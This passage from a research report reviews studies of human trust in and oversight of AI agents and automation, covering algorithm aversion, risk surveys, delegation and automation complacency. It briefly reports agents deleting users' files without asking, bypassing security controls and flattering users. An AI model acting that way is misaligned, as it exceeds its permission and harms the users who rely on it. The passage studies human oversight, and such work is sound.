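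People who had watched the model forecast had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. This also happened when the alternative was someone else's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded from the five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

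Turning away from the model was an error because it outperformed people in every study, but leaving an agent after a catastrophe may be reasonable. In the earlier example, one failure in 200 runs was enough to make it 99% likely that the agent was the more dangerous one. The evidence also differs, because a model that predicts students' results will almost inevitably get some wrong. Participants could therefore see several modest errors within 15 forecasts, while an agent's user is more likely to see a long series of successes and then one disaster.

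Participants in the experiment also had to use either the model or their own judgement for all ten paid forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Agents usually allow something similar. After a bad deletion, for example, a user might keep the agent for email but bar it from her files. Whether this makes her safer depends on what she can control. Editing an agent's drafts could restore her confidence without making its delete commands any safer.

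Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This is consistent with the earlier result if people trust an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it err, as Dietvorst and colleagues had expected. New users of an agent might then trust it too much, and those who have just seen it fail might trust it too little.

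Researchers also use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% in a sample from West Point, the US military academy. These are the rates at which people rejected correct advice, so they don't show how many people abandon an algorithm after a mistake. Encountering a failure also doesn't always cause alarm. In one survey about AI agents, people who had encountered a failure rated it less severe.

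### How bad the mistake is, and when it comes

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compared severe mistakes with mild ones, which the forecasting studies didn't do. Its 364 participants, recruited online, played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator looking for images harmful to children. Each watched an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image, and this came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no mistakes. Another 117 people had already rated how severe the false alarms were.

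Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. When the mistake came on the last image, the average was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. The system had classified 13 of 14 images correctly in both cases, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

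The effects of severity and timing both remained when Freel and colleagues excluded the people who saw no mistakes, but the evidence that a late mistake is especially damaging when it is severe became weaker (p = 0.08). Direct comparisons between groups showed significant differences only for the military role, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Freel and colleagues also review earlier experiments with robots, which gave conflicting results on whether early or late errors harm trust more.

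The last mistake may also have looked worst because participants rated the system straight after the final image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to watch the system recover. A user who loses a folder in March and keeps the agent may have had a hundred clean runs by June, which makes her more like the participants who saw the mistake first. Some of those in the social media role wrote that the correct answers afterwards had won them over. People in the military role were more likely to stay wary after a severe early mistake.

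These results apply to agents only if people react to an irreversible loss of their own as they do to a false alarm in a role-play. A moderator can overrule a false alarm and put the image back, which isn't possible when an agent has deleted the only copy of a file. Freel and colleagues also measured trust, not use, so a score of 2.72 doesn't show how many people would have switched the system off.

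## Surveys of what people fear, delegate and demand

Gambles and classified images are only stand-ins for agents. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly which failures they expect, which tasks they would hand over, and how safe a machine must be before they will use it. The answers show what people say they would accept, and they depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

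Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to infer which risks people accept from those they already tolerate. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people instead. Their 76 participants, from a US civic group called the League of Women Voters, assessed the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, and said whether each one's risk was acceptable. They then rated each risk on nine qualities, such as how new it is and whether people take it on voluntarily. Psychologists call this the psychometric approach.

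Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards that seem new, for example, also tend to seem poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues could therefore reduce the nine qualities to two factors. The first, dread, is high for hazards that cause gut-level fear, can kill many people at once and are likely to be fatal when something goes wrong. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for risks that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

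Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 US adults (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The same two factors explained the pattern, and the ranking of the 30 hazards by risk changed little (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order). The 33 participants who judged risk gave the least dangerous item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The other ratings help explain the difference. On scales from 1 to 7, nuclear power scored 5.3 for dread and motor vehicles 2.6. Participants also thought that skill and care could protect people much better from car accidents (4.4) than from nuclear ones (2.2).

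People can consider a hazard very dangerous without wanting it made safer. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, participants in 1978 generally considered current risks too high and wanted the largest reductions for the hazards they saw as riskiest. By 2013, perceived risk and desired reduction were nearly unrelated. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet the average answer was that their current level of risk was about right. So even if a poll found that people think agents are risky, we couldn't infer how much safer they want agents to be.

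### Agents on the nine scales

Most of the placements below are inferences from reported incidents, because none of the surveys in this section had people rate agents on these nine qualities. The last column shows which placements have any supporting survey data.

| Quality | Where a catastrophic agent failure probably falls | Survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or involuntary | Using the agent is voluntary, but the harmful action is usually a surprise | None |
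| Immediate or delayed | The damage is immediate, though the user may discover it late | Partial: 73 users rated how easy failures are to notice |
| Known to the people exposed | Poorly known | Indirect: the same users recalled few kinds of failure without help |
| Known to science | Causes partly known, rate in ordinary use unknown | None |
| Controllable | Users can limit access and keep backups, but can rarely interrupt | None |
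| New or old | New | None |
| One victim at a time or many at once | Usually one user at a time | None |
| Calmly accepted or dreaded | Uncertain | None |
| Likely to be fatal | Rarely fatal | Partial: the 73 users rated seriousness, but not the chance of death |

On this reading, agent failures are unfamiliar but score low on two parts of dread, because they seldom kill anyone and usually affect one user at a time. Food colouring had a similar profile in 2013. Participants thought its risks were less well known to the people exposed to them than those of any other item, but they gave it a risk score of 17, among the lowest. They still wanted it to be about three times safer. People might likewise feel little alarm about agents but generally want them to be safer.

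The comparison is rough because participants were judging the risk of dying. Someone with 15 years of family photographs in one folder may well dread losing them, which a scale built around deaths would miss. People also disagreed considerably about risk, with an agreement score of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average position for agents might reflect the views of few users.

### Failures people expect from a chatbot

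Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 US adults in August 2025 through Prolific, which recruits paid participants. Each person read one of 24 situations, most involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. Roughly half read only what the user was doing, such as looking for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with a cereal that contained nuts.

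Waso produces text and images and can't delete files or spend money, but the survey still helps show which dangers come to mind. When people had to name something that could go wrong, 28% of responses mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned made-up information. People rarely brought up problems that users can't see on the screen, such as how developers collect data. Li and colleagues think this is because people notice the failures they experience directly. If so, people may not readily think of an agent quietly overwriting a file either.

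People's worries depended more on the situation than on the type of mistake. Li and colleagues classed the nut recipe as a failure of common sense, along with a case in which Waso told someone preparing a trivia quiz that no African country begins with K. People reading about the quiz worried about wasted time and false beliefs, while those reading about the recipe worried about injury. Participants named similar risks whether or not they had read about the failure. One participant used AI for recipes but would not do so for the allergic friend, because "It could be life and death."

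People can evidently recognise high stakes when the request makes them obvious. William Baude's request to renumber some pages gave no such warning.

Participants considered most of the failures likely, although they rated bodily harm as less likely than other consequences. It is hard to infer an individual user's risk from these answers, because participants rated how likely the failure they had read about, or something similar, was to happen "in the real world". A failure that affects one conversation in a million is almost certain to happen at least once in ten million conversations, so "very likely" could be correct even for an extremely rare failure.

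The story format may also have raised the estimates. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 people in the US using a list of chatbot risks instead. Li and colleagues report that those participants considered most of the risks unlikely, and suspect that concrete stories make failures easier to imagine. Stories may produce better answers for that reason, but they can also make a rare event feel common.

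When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with harms from generative AI, allowing more than one answer, 49% of participants named governments or regulators, 47% named AI companies and 12% named users. Most participants would therefore not regard a user's click on "allow" as the main safeguard.

These participants were far more familiar with AI than the public. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center study that Li and colleagues cite. The survey's title also mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people already interested in it.

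### Tasks people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about agents specifically. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI each considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. They said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest.

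The table gives six of the nine areas. The average runs from 0 for no delegation to 4 for the entire task.

| Area | Average delegation | Answers choosing the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

A quarter of people would delegate communication tasks to an agent, but these included translating and summarising, and the email task involved drafting messages, not necessarily sending them. A sixth would delegate finance tasks, but most of these involved analysing accounts or planning budgets, and only managing subscriptions clearly included starting or stopping payments. These figures therefore don't show how many people would let an agent send their email or handle their money. The travel tasks ranged from booking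 flights to making a packing list. Each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few to compare tasks reliably.

The question also assumed that the agent could do the task, so people may be willing to delegate less than their answers suggest to an agent that loses 10,000 dollars on one run in 10,000. People who wanted little or no AI help could choose "The consequences of a mistake would be too serious" as a reason, but Wheeler and colleagues don't report how many did.

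Wheeler and colleagues found that trust had the strongest link with delegation. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more delegation. On average, people trusted an agent (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a human working with AI (3.43). Privacy worries differed a great deal between areas but did not predict delegation after adjustment for trust and other factors.

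Participants who wanted at least a little help also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from these descriptions that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work but a person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. The question didn't ask about this, so the share who want a final say may be much higher, but these answers can't show that most people do.

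This sample was also unusually experienced with AI. About 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used language models at least daily. A national poll would be better evidence of what the public would allow. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more worried than excited about the spread of AI into everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it affects them personally. Those questions covered AI in general, so we can't use them to estimate how many Americans would let an agent pay a bill or send an email.

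### Users who had met a failure

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues from Microsoft and Georgia Tech studied people who already delegated work to agents. They first searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent failing its user. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, from excessive flattery to bypassing security controls.

In July and August 2026 they then surveyed 73 experienced users, of whom 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Participants read descriptions of five categories of failure, each with a short scenario, and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. Participants also rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate in future.

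Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked each participant to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Of the 73 participants, 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. How often people recalled a category was unrelated to how many had experienced it (a correlation of -0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it beforehand.

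Poor memory may explain only part of this mismatch. Participants had to describe one failure, and people asked for a single example will probably choose a striking one over a common one. The scenarios could also have led some participants to recognise a failure too readily. Either way, asking users what has gone wrong is a poor way to count minor failures and near misses, which they are much more likely to forget than a serious loss such as a thesis.

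Participants expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of -0.61 across the 23 categories). One of the serious, hard-to-notice categories was taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, which is close to the subject of this report. Participants were judging scenarios, and Mittal and colleagues did not test whether people would catch the failures. Some of the pattern comes from failures that are both obvious and mild, such as asking for permission too often. People may also consider a hidden failure worse because it has longer to do damage. That would be reasonable for deleted files, since a user who notices after Apple's 30-day recovery period can no longer restore them.

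The 73 participants gave 365 sets of ratings on five-point scales. In 187 sets the person had experienced the failure, in 114 they had not but found it plausible, and in 64 they found it implausible. The table shows how the ratings of people who had not experienced the failure differed from those of people who had.

| People who had not experienced the failure | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate |
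|---|---|---|---|
| Found it plausible | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
| Found it implausible | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower (could be chance) | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure considered it less severe and were more willing to keep delegating. Users may accept an agent's failures once they know what those failures are like, but there are several other possible explanations.

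### Why experience might go with milder ratings

Mittal and colleagues say their result follows the description-experience gap, in which people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn it from experience. The resemblance is fairly loose. In the gambling experiments, the gap was in how much a rare outcome influenced people's choices, whereas Mittal and colleagues' participants rated how bad an outcome was. Most of the gap in the gambling experiments arose because people with few draws never saw the rare outcome, but the milder ratings here came from people who had experienced the failure. Many of the failures were also not rare, since people had experienced them in just over half of the ratings.

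A simpler possibility is that the failures people had experienced were milder than those others imagined. One participant's agent made changes beyond what he asked for. He used Git to discard them, redid the work himself and rated the failure "slightly serious". Someone reading about the same kind of failure might picture changes that nobody could undo. The statistical model adjusts for differences between categories of failure, but it can't adjust for differences in severity within one.

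People who suffered the worst failures may also have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of a study of frequent users. Suppose 100 people experience a certain kind of failure. It is minor for 80 of them, who rate it 2 out of 5, and disastrous for the other 20, who rate it 5. The average is 2.6. If those 20 stop using agents, the average among the remaining users falls to 2.0, even though nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers who correctly guessed the original average would then rate the failure 0.6 higher than the experienced users, the same difference as in the first row of the table.

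Mittal and colleagues also suggest that experienced users have learned practical remedies. These users more often proposed clearer instructions or more checking, while people who had only imagined the failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions. Knowing a remedy is a good reason to worry less about a repairable failure, but it is less reassuring for catastrophes, because Craig had given clear instructions and still lost 48,218 files.

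Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who are relaxed about failures may delegate more and therefore run into more of them. The model accounts for participants who rate everything as mild, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Tolsdorf and colleagues similarly found that people who used chatbots more often tended to see them as less risky, but it is also unclear there which causes which.

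To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a failure, record how much each person lost, and keep in touch with those who quit. They would also need more people who had suffered severe failures. Participants in this study rated exposure of private information among the most serious categories, but only one of the 14 people who read about it had experienced it.

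### Safety demands for self-driving cars

Researchers studying self-driving cars have shown people a failure rate and asked whether they would accept it, which Li, Wheeler, Mittal and their colleagues did not do. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people about scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, for both human-driven and self-driving cars, and estimated how the share of people who accepted the risk changed with its level. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept them. Their risk had to be about a hundredth of current traffic risk for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

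The fourfold or fivefold figure is relative to human drivers, while the hundredfold figure is relative to today's roads, which many people may already consider too dangerous. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted motor vehicles in general to be 7.9 times safer if they had judged risks first and 4.7 times safer if they had judged benefits first. Some of the hundredfold demand may therefore reflect unhappiness with current road safety rather than distrust of machines.

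Such multiples are also imprecise, so it would be unwise to treat "five times safer" as an engineering specification. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated skiing much less risky than handguns, but wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and handguns to stay roughly as they were.

In three studies with 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. Their explanations include algorithm aversion and most drivers' belief that they are better than average. A car twice as safe as the average driver has little appeal for someone who believes she is already three times as safe. People may judge agents the same way. A user who is sure she would never delete the wrong folder may compare an agent with a perfect record, even if her own isn't perfect.

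### Limits of the comparison with cars

Users could reasonably accept a higher failure rate from an agent than from a car, especially if they have backups. A car crash can kill people, while an agent's mistake usually loses its user money or files, or embarrasses them.

Cars also endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in whether the passenger's car drives itself. When an agent deletes its user's files, most of the harm falls on the person who chose to use it, but an agent that sends a private message to the wrong person can harm someone who never agreed to its use. People might therefore demand more safety from an agent that sends messages than from one that sorts photographs, even if the user sees both as equally risky.

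Regulation also differs between cars and personal agents. Governments license drivers, count crashes and can ban unsafe cars, while users mostly decide for themselves how much access to give an agent. There is no official count of how often people delete their own files, so "five times as safe as a person" is hard to turn into a number.

Suppose a user loses an irreplaceable folder through her own mistakes once every ten years. An agent five times as safe would lose one every 50 years, or once in 3.65 million actions if it takes 200 actions a day. But if she gives the agent ten times as much file work as she used to do herself, and it is five times as safe per task, she would lose folders twice as often as before. A survey asking how safe an agent must be would need to specify whether safety is measured per task or per year.

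## Experiments on people monitoring reliable machines

Someone who says in a survey that an agent must be very safe may still stop watching it after it has worked well for a few weeks. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for people's tendency to check an automated system less once it has usually been right. The idea comes from aviation, where crews supervise autopilots that seldom fail, and many of the experiments use simple flight simulators. Unlike surveys, these experiments measure which failures people catch.

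### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulator, in half-hour sessions. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for one group, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the other.

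After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were doing much worse than people with the changing one. On average, they caught about a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with about four in five for the other group. In the second experiment, people had only the engine to watch, and they caught nearly every malfunction however reliable the routine was. So the malfunctions were easy enough to see, and people in the first experiment missed them because they weren't watching the engine while they did other work.

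People also monitored poorly when the automated routine consistently missed nearly half of all malfunctions. "Complacency" describes this result badly, because they had little reason to trust the routine. They may have settled into a habit, which changes in reliability kept disrupting for people whose routine varied.

These participants had many failures to catch. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people only one failure to catch, either early or late in the session. Among people who also had other tasks, fewer caught the failure when it came late. Having a single failure to catch is closer to the situation of an agent's user, who may see one catastrophe in years of use.

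### The same events with and without an aid

A fair test of automation also needs people who do the job without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this kind that she and two colleagues published in 1999. In it, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, following a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

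Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the six events on which the aid was silent | 59% | 97% |
| Responded correctly when the aid's advice was wrong (six events) | 35% | about 100% |
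| Responded correctly on the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These percentages come from Skitka's averages. She gives 65% for the first figure in her discussion, but students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which leaves 59%. The "about 100%" comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. Any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing a silent event, which may be why students without the aid did better on silent events than on ordinary ones.

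The aid prevented about 11 ordinary errors per student and caused about six new ones, so the students with the aid did better overall. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless said the result should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. The aid does more good than harm if all errors are equally serious, but not if the new errors are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevents. A personal agent's errors range from a missed appointment to a lost thesis, so the ratio could be much higher than 1.8.

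Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the missed events, because students on average thought it announced only 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The more often students thought the aid gave bad advice, the fewer errors they made. But errors were more strongly linked to agreeing that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". Students who agreed missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong advice (0.66). Users can evidently know that a machine makes mistakes and still rely on it without checking.

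Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some learned in training that they must verify each instruction. None of this had a measurable effect on either kind of error. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so the pairs had little attention to spare. Students who were taught about the errors people make with such aids followed wrong advice 2.6 times out of six instead of 3.8, but the teaching did not reduce their errors on events the aid missed.

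*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of one's own checks. However, Skitka's result suggests that training can at least reduce this bias.

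### Systems that hardly ever fail

An aid that errs on 12 events in 100 is much less reliable than most machines people supervise. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. The experiment also tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable and as people gained experience with it. It was also worse on displays that demanded more thought.

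Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. Bailey's (2004) dissertation on two very similar studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found the same among people who said they used automation often. Trust may cause people to miss failures, but a reliable system also gives them less practice at spotting failures, so they might do badly even if their trust stayed the same.

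Reliability doesn't always affect how well people detect failures. In a simulated control task, 96 people watched several displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and detected failures at about the same rate on all three. But even the most reliable display failed once in 20 times, which would be intolerable if each failure were an agent deleting a user's folder.

People may also fail to notice when a reliable machine gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could drop without warning. They were less likely to report a small drop if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%. A five-point drop would increase errors by half in the first case but only by a fifth in the second, so people more often missed the proportionally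 larger change. An agent's user would be even less likely to notice an update that raised the catastrophe rate from 1 in 100,000 actions to 1 in 50,000.

### The prevalence effect

This kind of failure also occurs when people search images directly instead of monitoring a machine. Airport screeners and radiologists miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this "prevalence effect" in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The last column below applies their miss rates to 10,000 images.

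| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap could be unfamiliarity, since a player who has hardly ever seen an item may not know what it looks like, just as an agent's user may not recognize a dangerous command.

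Sawyer and Hancock tested the effect on email in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed when attacks made up 1% of the messages. At that rate each person received only three attacks, so individual scores mean little. But the task resembles an agent user's work more closely than screening luggage does, because people had to judge whether a routine-looking item was safe while working through many others. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that by stopping most attacks, a spam filter makes people worse at recognising the ones that get through.

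Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing these misses, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. This method also produced more false alarms. An agent could similarly show users an occasional fake dangerous request, but they would probably find it irritating and might refuse more legitimate actions.

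People miss some targets because they respond too hastily. In another laboratory search task, people who could correct their last answer often caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. A short delay before a deletion takes effect might help some users in the same way, though not those who never understood what they were deleting.

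### Why the remaining failures are harder to catch

The experiments suggest that people become complacent because a reliable machine seldom fails. Nearly every check finds nothing, so users have little reason to keep looking and shift their attention to other work that rewards it. When the machine finally fails, they notice late or not at all. The 1993 experiment gives the most direct evidence that other work contributes, because the poor monitoring disappeared when people had only one thing to watch.

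Checking less often can also lead users to check even less, because they see fewer of the agent's small mistakes and overestimate its reliability.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that people are bad at watching, since even a motivated person cannot keep it up for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. They also become bad at taking over through lack of practice, and they must do it when conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems, which need people to step in least often, might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

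Her point about speed applies to agents too. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Craig's script, for example, deleted files far too fast for anyone to review them.

These findings do not show that a less reliable agent would be safer. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer, but the number missed still fell by more than 90%. The game results are less reassuring. If players find 92% of a forbidden item that appears in 1% of bags and 27% of one that appears in 0.1%, they would miss the first 80 times in 100,000 bags and the second 73 times, so making an item ten times rarer would hardly change how many got through.

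This matters for any safety estimate that assumes people catch a fixed share of failures. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches nine in ten catastrophic actions, which cuts their rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million. If the developer makes the agent ten times safer and the reviewer still catches nine in ten, the rate falls to one in 10 million. But if the reviewer grows careless and catches only half, the rate falls to one in 2 million, which is half of what it was instead of a tenth.

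The relevant rate is how often the actions a user reviews are dangerous, and a developer can raise it without making the agent any worse. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a user asked to approve every action sees one harmful request in 1,000. If a filter sends the user only the 20 most doubtful of those actions, and the harmful one is among them, the user sees one in 20. The prevalence effect suggests that the user would then be more likely to catch it. But any harmful action the filter misses gets no human review.

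### When looking away is the right decision

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers measured complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible person looks most often at whatever is most likely to fail or would do the most damage, and less often at a reliable machine. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss failures that happen between looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher must know how often the person looked and how often they should have.

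A simple calculation makes the objection concrete for agents. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $d$ the chance that a check would catch the harm, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

$$p \, d \, L > c$$

Suppose a check takes ten seconds, which the user values at 5 cents, and catches 90% of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, checking is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about 56 dollars. If the agent becomes a hundred times safer, that threshold rises to about 5,600 dollars. It then makes sense for the user to stop checking a 300-dollar purchase but to keep checking anything that could delete the only copy of a thesis. Users can reasonably check a safer agent less, but how much less should depend on what could be lost.

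Skitka's experiment partly supports Moray and Inagaki. Students with the aid scored higher overall, so relying on it was a reasonable way to get the most answers right, even though it led them to miss some events. Following the aid's advice when the gauges contradicted it is harder to defend, since the students knew the gauges were always right. The 1993 experiment is also harder to explain as good use of attention. People whose routine always missed nearly half of the malfunctions caught fewer than people whose routine kept changing, even though the first group had more to catch and therefore more reason to look.

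To separate complacency from sensible attention, an experiment would have to record where people look, either with an eye tracker or by hiding each reading until they open it. The researchers would set the failure rate, the penalty for missing a failure and the penalty for each look, and tell participants all three so that they could in principle work out the best rate of checking. They would then vary the penalty for misses while keeping the failure rate constant. Sensible participants would check more when that penalty rose, while complacent ones would check too little at every level or ignore the penalty. Researchers could also use these records to identify participants who looked straight at a failure but didn't recognise it, a problem that better attention alone would not fix.

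Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used nearly this design in 2008. People using an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system had to open each reading they wanted to see. The researchers compared the readings people opened with those needed to confirm each diagnosis. People tended to open too few, though those who had seen the aid fail during training opened more. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because fully confirming every diagnosis may take more time than it is worth.

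### Glancing at an agent between other tasks

The central finding probably applies to personal agents. People use an agent so that they can do something else, and participants in the 1993 study monitored poorly when they had other tasks to do. The results also don't depend on the habits of pilots, since Skitka's participants were students and Mitroff and Biggs's were people playing a game. People who review an agent's prompts also catch fewer bad actions as a session goes on.

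A bigger difference is how much effort checking takes. The simulators kept the correct information on the screen all the time, so people only had to look at it. An agent's user may have to open a folder, find out whether a backup exists and understand a command. By the calculation above, a check that takes five minutes is worth doing far less often than one that takes ten seconds. Some users who click "allow" without looking may therefore be choosing sensibly, given a badly designed tool.

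Permission prompts also change the kind of mistake people can make. The gauges in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was looking elsewhere missed the event. A permission prompt stops the agent until the user responds, so the user will notice it but may approve something harmful. That mistake is more like following the aid's wrong advice than missing an event it never announced. When an agent acts without asking, as William Baude's did, the user may miss what it did because nothing tells them to look.

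Professional operators have support that agent users lack. Pilots have procedures, colleagues and regular practice with failures in simulators, the sort of training Bainbridge recommended. Few people will train for even an hour to supervise an assistant they use to save time. The experiments may therefore overestimate how much ordinary users check.

Other differences could make users more careful. The students had nothing of their own to lose, while an agent's user could lose years of photographs. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but a target's frequency still affected their searching more than its reward did. The rewards in such an experiment are small, and someone who knows that a folder is irreplaceable might behave differently, but many users don't know which folder the agent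 is about to touch.

The frequency of failure is the hardest condition for experiments to reproduce. Skitka's aid failed to give an alert about once every 11 minutes, while a catastrophic agent failure might happen once in several years. Extending the trend suggests that users would be very unlikely to catch such a failure, but no laboratory session lasts long enough to test this. There is also little evidence from modern AI tools. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and described research on over-reliance in AI-driven workplaces as still limited.

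## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

In 2026, four research groups studied people supervising AI agents. Two counted how often people refused an agent's harmful or unrequested actions. A third asked students how they felt about what an agent had just done for them, and the fourth tested whether people could find mistakes in an agent's record of its work. Only Yan's group set out to study people who don't work with software.

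### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

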